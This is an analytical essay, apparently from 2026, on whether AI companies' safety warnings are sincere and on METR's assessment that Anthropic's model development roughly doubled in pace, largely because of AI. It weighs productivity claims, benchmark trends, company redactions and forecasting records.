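A company's decision to pause training or delay a release is better evidence of what its executives believe than their remarks on podcasts. OpenAI temporarily paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, on its latest models while it strengthened its monitoring and security, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic warns investors AI could threaten humanity in its IPO prospectus*. In late September it also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results in safety tests.

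Both decisions slowed OpenAI in a close race, and a company that thought its models harmless would have had little reason to make them. However, the decisions show only that OpenAI considered these particular models unreliable, which falls far short of believing in the Singularity. A carmaker would also delay a car after finding faulty brakes. OpenAI had just had to explain a break-in at another company, and fear of lawsuits and regulators could have led to the same pauses.

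The Los Angeles Times reported that Altman also signalled that OpenAI would not go ahead with its share listing while safety risks were growing. If he meant it, he was postponing, though not cancelling, the listing that critics had described as his motive in July. But investors were becoming uneasy about AI spending that autumn, and other companies were delaying their listings because of the markets.

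In July, more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Many of them presumably own shares that would be worth less if development slowed, so the letter is hard to explain as an attempt to raise share prices. But they asked for a rule that would bind everyone, and they gave up nothing by signing unless the government agreed. Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of sincerity, because he gave up his job whether or not anyone else acted.

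By late September Altman and Musk, who had both declared the Singularity, had echoed Amodei's appeal for a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic argues that a company that paused alone would let its competitors move ahead. That may well be true, but it also means an executive can call for a slowdown without giving anything up until his rivals agree.

Critics respond by pointing to promises that companies have dropped. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares Anthropic's safety pledges with its valuation. In September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. It removed that promise in February 2026, the month it raised money at a valuation of $380 billion. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that such a commitment made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".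 Anthropic therefore dropped the promise when keeping it might have become expensive. Tech Trenches doesn't claim that the money caused the change, and the dates can't establish that it did, because competition had also become fiercer as Anthropic grew.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which Amodei defended Anthropic's record to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Amodei listed sacrifices the company had made, including delaying the release of its Mythos model, strictly filtering against biological misuse and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin cited $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on automating AI research and the abandoned pledge as counterexamples.

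Amodei correctly observed that critics could suggest an ulterior motive for every item on his list. Delaying Mythos lost Anthropic sales, but it also signaled that the company had built something too powerful to release. Turning away Chinese customers lost sales too, but it may have pleased officials in Washington. No evidence could count against a theory that explains every sacrifice this way, which was also Lepore's complaint about disruption. The same is true of treating every sacrifice as proof of good faith. Critics would find it much harder to explain away a long pause that a company made alone while its rivals carried on.

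David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian members of parliament that the idea that worries about extinction were a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", because the worries were decades older than the companies. In the same testimony, published by openparliament.ca, he conceded that the companies may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. The age of the worries does show that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't invent them. Krueger thinks the chief executives are frightened of what they are a few years from building, and that they would like someone to step in and defuse the race.

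Samuel Marks, an engineer at Anthropic, says that more senior employees there tend to be more worried. Senior people usually know more about unreleased models, which would make their worry informative. They also usually own more shares, so a determined sceptic can attribute the pattern to financial interest.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, who quotes Marks, accepts that the employees mean what they say. He argues that if they really believe they are building something that could kill billions of people, continuing to build it is worse than exaggerating to raise money.

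## Is AI speeding up its own development? The measurements of 2026

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that AI might soon speed up the company's research dramatically. On 5 November 2026, three days after Anthropic amended the prospectus, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI.

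Whether this is the start of an intelligence explosion depends on what has sped up. AI may make individual researchers faster. It may also make a company's models improve faster, but faster researchers don't guarantee this, because they may still have to wait for their experiments to run. Or each improvement in the models may speed up research enough to sustain the acceleration. Only this last case would be an intelligence explosion, and in the growth model described earlier it requires r, the returns to research, to be above 1.

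In July, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham presented a paper that models whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself, according to METR's *Notes*. Such a model can show how strong the feedback would need to be, but the actual strength has to be measured inside a laboratory.

### Faster researchers

The AI companies' best-known figures measure how much help their researchers get from AI. Anthropic said in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's working software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This share doesn't measure how much research got done, and it could rise without research getting any faster.

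Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, noted that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. But he argued that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output.

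As an illustration, if coding accounts for a third of the value of research work, a standard economic formula implies that eight times as much code doubles output, since the cube root of eight is two. If coding accounts for half, output is multiplied by 2.8. But if AI systems use twice as many lines to do the same job, the true increase in code is only fourfold, and output is multiplied by about 1.6 when coding accounts for a third. Kwa said that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

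In September Anthropic published a broader measure, by which Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so they were not independent.

OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI reported that a person still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. It hopes to have an AI system that can advance deep learning research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. By these definitions, neither company claims that AI can do its research without people yet.

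Employees report much larger gains. In October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The estimates came from informal Slack polls answered with emoji, and METR treated them as very weak evidence.

A randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 gives good reason to distrust such answers. Experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools were making them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the slowdown may well have disappeared. But the programmers were wrong about the direction of the effect, and nothing suggests that people have since become better at judging it.

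People can also overestimate the value of a speedup even when they judge its size correctly. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey of AI use at work, while warning that people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) recounts an Anthropic researcher's explanation that programming a single idea once took up to two days, so colleagues left some experiments undone, whereas with AI they try far more ideas. Someone who now does in an hour what used to take two days is far faster at that task, but the company gains much less if the task was worth skipping before.

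Even if staff really were 12 times as fast, the company might progress only twice as fast. Suppose, for illustration, that people's work takes up 55% of the time needed for each improvement, and waiting for experiments and training runs takes the other 45%. Making people 12 times as fast would then roughly double the pace, and making them infinitely fast would raise it to only 2.2 times the original. With these shares, a company that had already doubled its pace this way would have little more to gain from faster staff.

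### How METR measured Anthropic's progress

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but received free use of AI models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

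The main evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score developed by the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks. Analysts can use the index to compare old and new models even if they were tested on different benchmarks. METR fitted trends to the scores of Anthropic's models and found that they had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

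| Estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

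The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty, because it covers only errors in each model's score. The result also depends on how far apart the analyst places the benchmark tasks on the difficulty scale. Suppose last year's best model could solve tasks up to a difficulty of 100, and this year's can solve some much harder ones. If the analyst places those harder tasks at 110, the gain is 10 points, but if they are placed at 120, the same answers show a gain of 20. Brinsa reports that most of METR's alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about equally well.

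The estimate also depends on the earlier pace. If Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 a year afterwards, the pace rose by a factor of 1.9. If the earlier tests understated the old models' abilities, and the true earlier gain was 13.5 points a year, the pace rose by a factor of only 1.4. METR got a lower figure when it included other developers' models. It considered a similar explanation for this, as well as the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

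Much of the case for a lasting acceleration rests on models that the public has never used. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a sceptic looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic made one large jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The unreleased models make a single jump less likely. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference between Anthropic's figure of 1.7 and METR's 1.9 to these models. METR dated each unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, but it did not ask to try the models and relied on Anthropic's scores.

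### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The pace of AI progress can nearly double with little help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, when AI systems could do very little research. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. This recent acceleration was about as large as Anthropic's, and its most likely cause was a better method that people had found. To attribute the 2026 acceleration to AI, METR therefore needed evidence of its cause as well as its size.

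METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. This matters because companies have long improved their models by spending more on chips. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. METR judged that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

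The 80% is AI's share of the increase in the pace of progress, not its share of all research. If the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI therefore multiplies the pace by 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. The table repeats this calculation for the range that METR thought plausible.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace without AI's help | AI multiplies the pace by |
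|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 1.2 |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.7 |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 |

If AI accounted for only half of a doubling, it would multiply the pace by about 1.3. METR based its guess about AI's share partly on evidence that readers cannot see, and called the guess substantially uncertain. A reader can reasonably accept that AI helps Anthropic improve its models but doubt that anyone can yet tell whether the multiplier is 1.3 or 1.7.

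AI also still contributes mainly by helping people. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants. According to Bot Mutiny, METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life" that it soon might.

### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could say that a passage was missing and whether a conclusion depended on it. It wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

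Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the removals. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the removed details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are believable, but because both favor withholding the details, nobody outside the company can tell whether Anthropic would have published them if safety had been the only consideration.

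Anthropic also withdrew one part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The check would not have changed the estimate of acceleration, but it would have helped outsiders judge whether Anthropic's safety work was keeping up.

METR has criticised Anthropic before, although it depends on the company for access and acknowledged that it could lose that access in future by criticising removals. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. A survey of employees had too few respondents and poorly chosen answer options, and Anthropic had counted a missing reply as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked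 that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's published case. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this case also relied heavily on material Anthropic had not published. METR's willingness to criticize Anthropic's reasoning while accepting its conclusion suggests that it was not simply trying to please the company.

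In its next public report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator.

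A speed-up of 1.97 is practically the same as 2, but a reader who sees "not yet by a factor of 2" may imagine 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic's public claim was more modest than its private estimate, which does not fit the usual charge of hype. A company interested only in exciting investors before a share listing would have advertised the higher number. But Anthropic also had a reason to be modest, because its Responsible Scaling Policy treats dramatic acceleration as a danger threshold, and if it reached that threshold it would have to explain what it would do about it.

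Whether Anthropic has reached that threshold is now in dispute. The prospectus said that no current model had been found to cross it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR colleague of the team who read the assessment, thought that Anthropic had probably passed the threshold. McCandlish promised that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy.

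### Tasks with clear answers

METR's estimate covers "well-specified tasks", the kind that a program or a language model can score. Benchmarks need such tasks, and so does much of reinforcement learning, because the system must receive a score after each attempt. Companies therefore concentrate their training on the work that analysts can measure most easily. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define.

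In software engineering, the gap between test scores and usable work can be wide. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems with automatic tests. In March, METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions from recent AI agents. At that rate, an agent that scored 80% on the tests would have produced acceptable work on only about 40% of the problems. A solution can produce the right output and still be hard to read, or break a convention that the rest of the program depends on.

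*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July by Kirgis and colleagues, describes two case studies. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. That work had not yet been published, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers, who knew the questions best, rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

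Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and both companies have released stronger models since July. The study is still good evidence that a system can do the programming for a research project without being able to carry out the whole project. It is also consistent with METR's finding, because a researcher freed from the engineering can spend more time choosing questions and checking answers. For acceleration to sustain itself, however, AI would have to take over more and more of that remaining work. Otherwise, the speed at which people can do it would limit progress.

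In September, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that OpenAI's models had made little progress on tests drawn from the company's real research tasks, even as their scores on other benchmarks climbed. If he is right, the models have improved fastest at work that contributes to AI research only indirectly. His argument does not directly contradict METR's assessment, which concerns Anthropic's models.

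### Forecasts that were too cautious

Sceptics have recently been poor at predicting what AI systems would be able to do. Tier 4 of FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that Epoch AI launched in July 2025, when the best system solved about 5% of them. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve. The best score was about 0.5% at its release in March 2026, and Astra reached 62.7% in September under ARC Prize's standard test conditions.

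The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, has acknowledged that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel substantially underestimates progress. The panel's median date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century, was 2050. It is too early to judge that date, but a forecast 24 years ahead is less convincing from people who have underestimated progress over one or two years.

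Some people close to the subject also expected too little acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR had expected diminishing returns to hold progress back unless some other input grew remarkably. Its conclusion is somewhat more credible because it changed its view in response to the evidence. Greenblatt's forecast looks low but may still be right, since METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3.

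These failures are a reason to distrust anyone who says a particular test is beyond AI. They are weaker evidence about whether AI is speeding up its own development. People could find a better training method that lets a system solve every problem in FrontierMath, and the next improvement might still depend on people finding another.

### Has the acceleration begun to feed itself?

There is strong evidence that AI makes researchers faster at some tasks, and fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models have improved faster as a result, at least on tasks with clear answers. The evidence does not yet show that the acceleration sustains itself.

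One year of faster progress can't show whether AI has raised the pace once or started an acceleration that feeds itself, because both would look the same at first. Suppose a company's score used to rise by 10 points a year, and it rises by 20 in the year after its researchers start using AI heavily. If AI has doubled the pace once, the score will keep rising by 20 points a year. If the acceleration feeds itself, the score might rise by 40 points the next year and 80 the year after.

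There are hints that the pace is still rising. METR said its estimate might be too low, partly because some growth rates had recently increased. The difference between Anthropic's figure of 1.7 and METR's 1.9 is another hint. If the lower figure were an average over ten months and the higher one an average over twelve, progress in the last two months would have run at about 2.9 times the old pace. But both figures come from lines fitted to a small number of models, and METR's confidence interval includes both.

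Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a better method for telling a one-off change from a rising pace. It fits several curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to four measures of AI capability and checks how well each curve predicts data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. The report appeared in April, before Anthropic's newest models existed. Someone could repeat the test in a year with many more of these newer models.

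Ord showed that the time between models limits how fast any feedback can run. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. That is roughly one every month or two. But each model may have taken longer than that to make, because a company can train several at once. To measure the feedback, an outsider would need to know when work on each model began and which earlier model helped with it.

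METR found no clear sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic then removed the details, which would be more useful than anything else it removed for judging whether the feedback can sustain itself, since a company might double its pace by using up the easy gains and then slow down.

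Extrapolation is a poor way to fill this gap. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI trends, as extending Anthropic's internal figures to near-full automation by the end of 2027. The two published figures for the work that Claude "leads" are 1% in February and 26% in August. A straight line through them reaches 90% in late 2027, while an S-curve, the usual shape when one method replaces another, reaches 90% in early 2027. The share could also level off well before 90% if Claude took over the easy work first. Neither curve shows how much faster the company would progress once Claude led most of its research.

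From outside the laboratories, METR's Cunningham and Nate Rush have looked for a faster rate of discovery in public records of mathematics, algorithms and computer security. Revenue is another possible measure. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first quarter of 2026. But he notes that Anthropic was partly taking market share from OpenAI, so it matters more whether the industry as a whole keeps growing faster once Anthropic has most of the market. Both measures lag well behind work inside the laboratories, because discoveries must first be published and products sold.

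Nearly everything else in the case for acceleration comes from the companies. They counted the merged code, rated the work that Claude leads and supplied the scores of the unreleased models. METR analysed those records independently, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems. Companies could make a speed-up easier to check without revealing how they achieved it. Anthropic has already let METR publish the dates when three secret models finished training. A longer list that also included when work on each model began would tell competitors little about how to build them.
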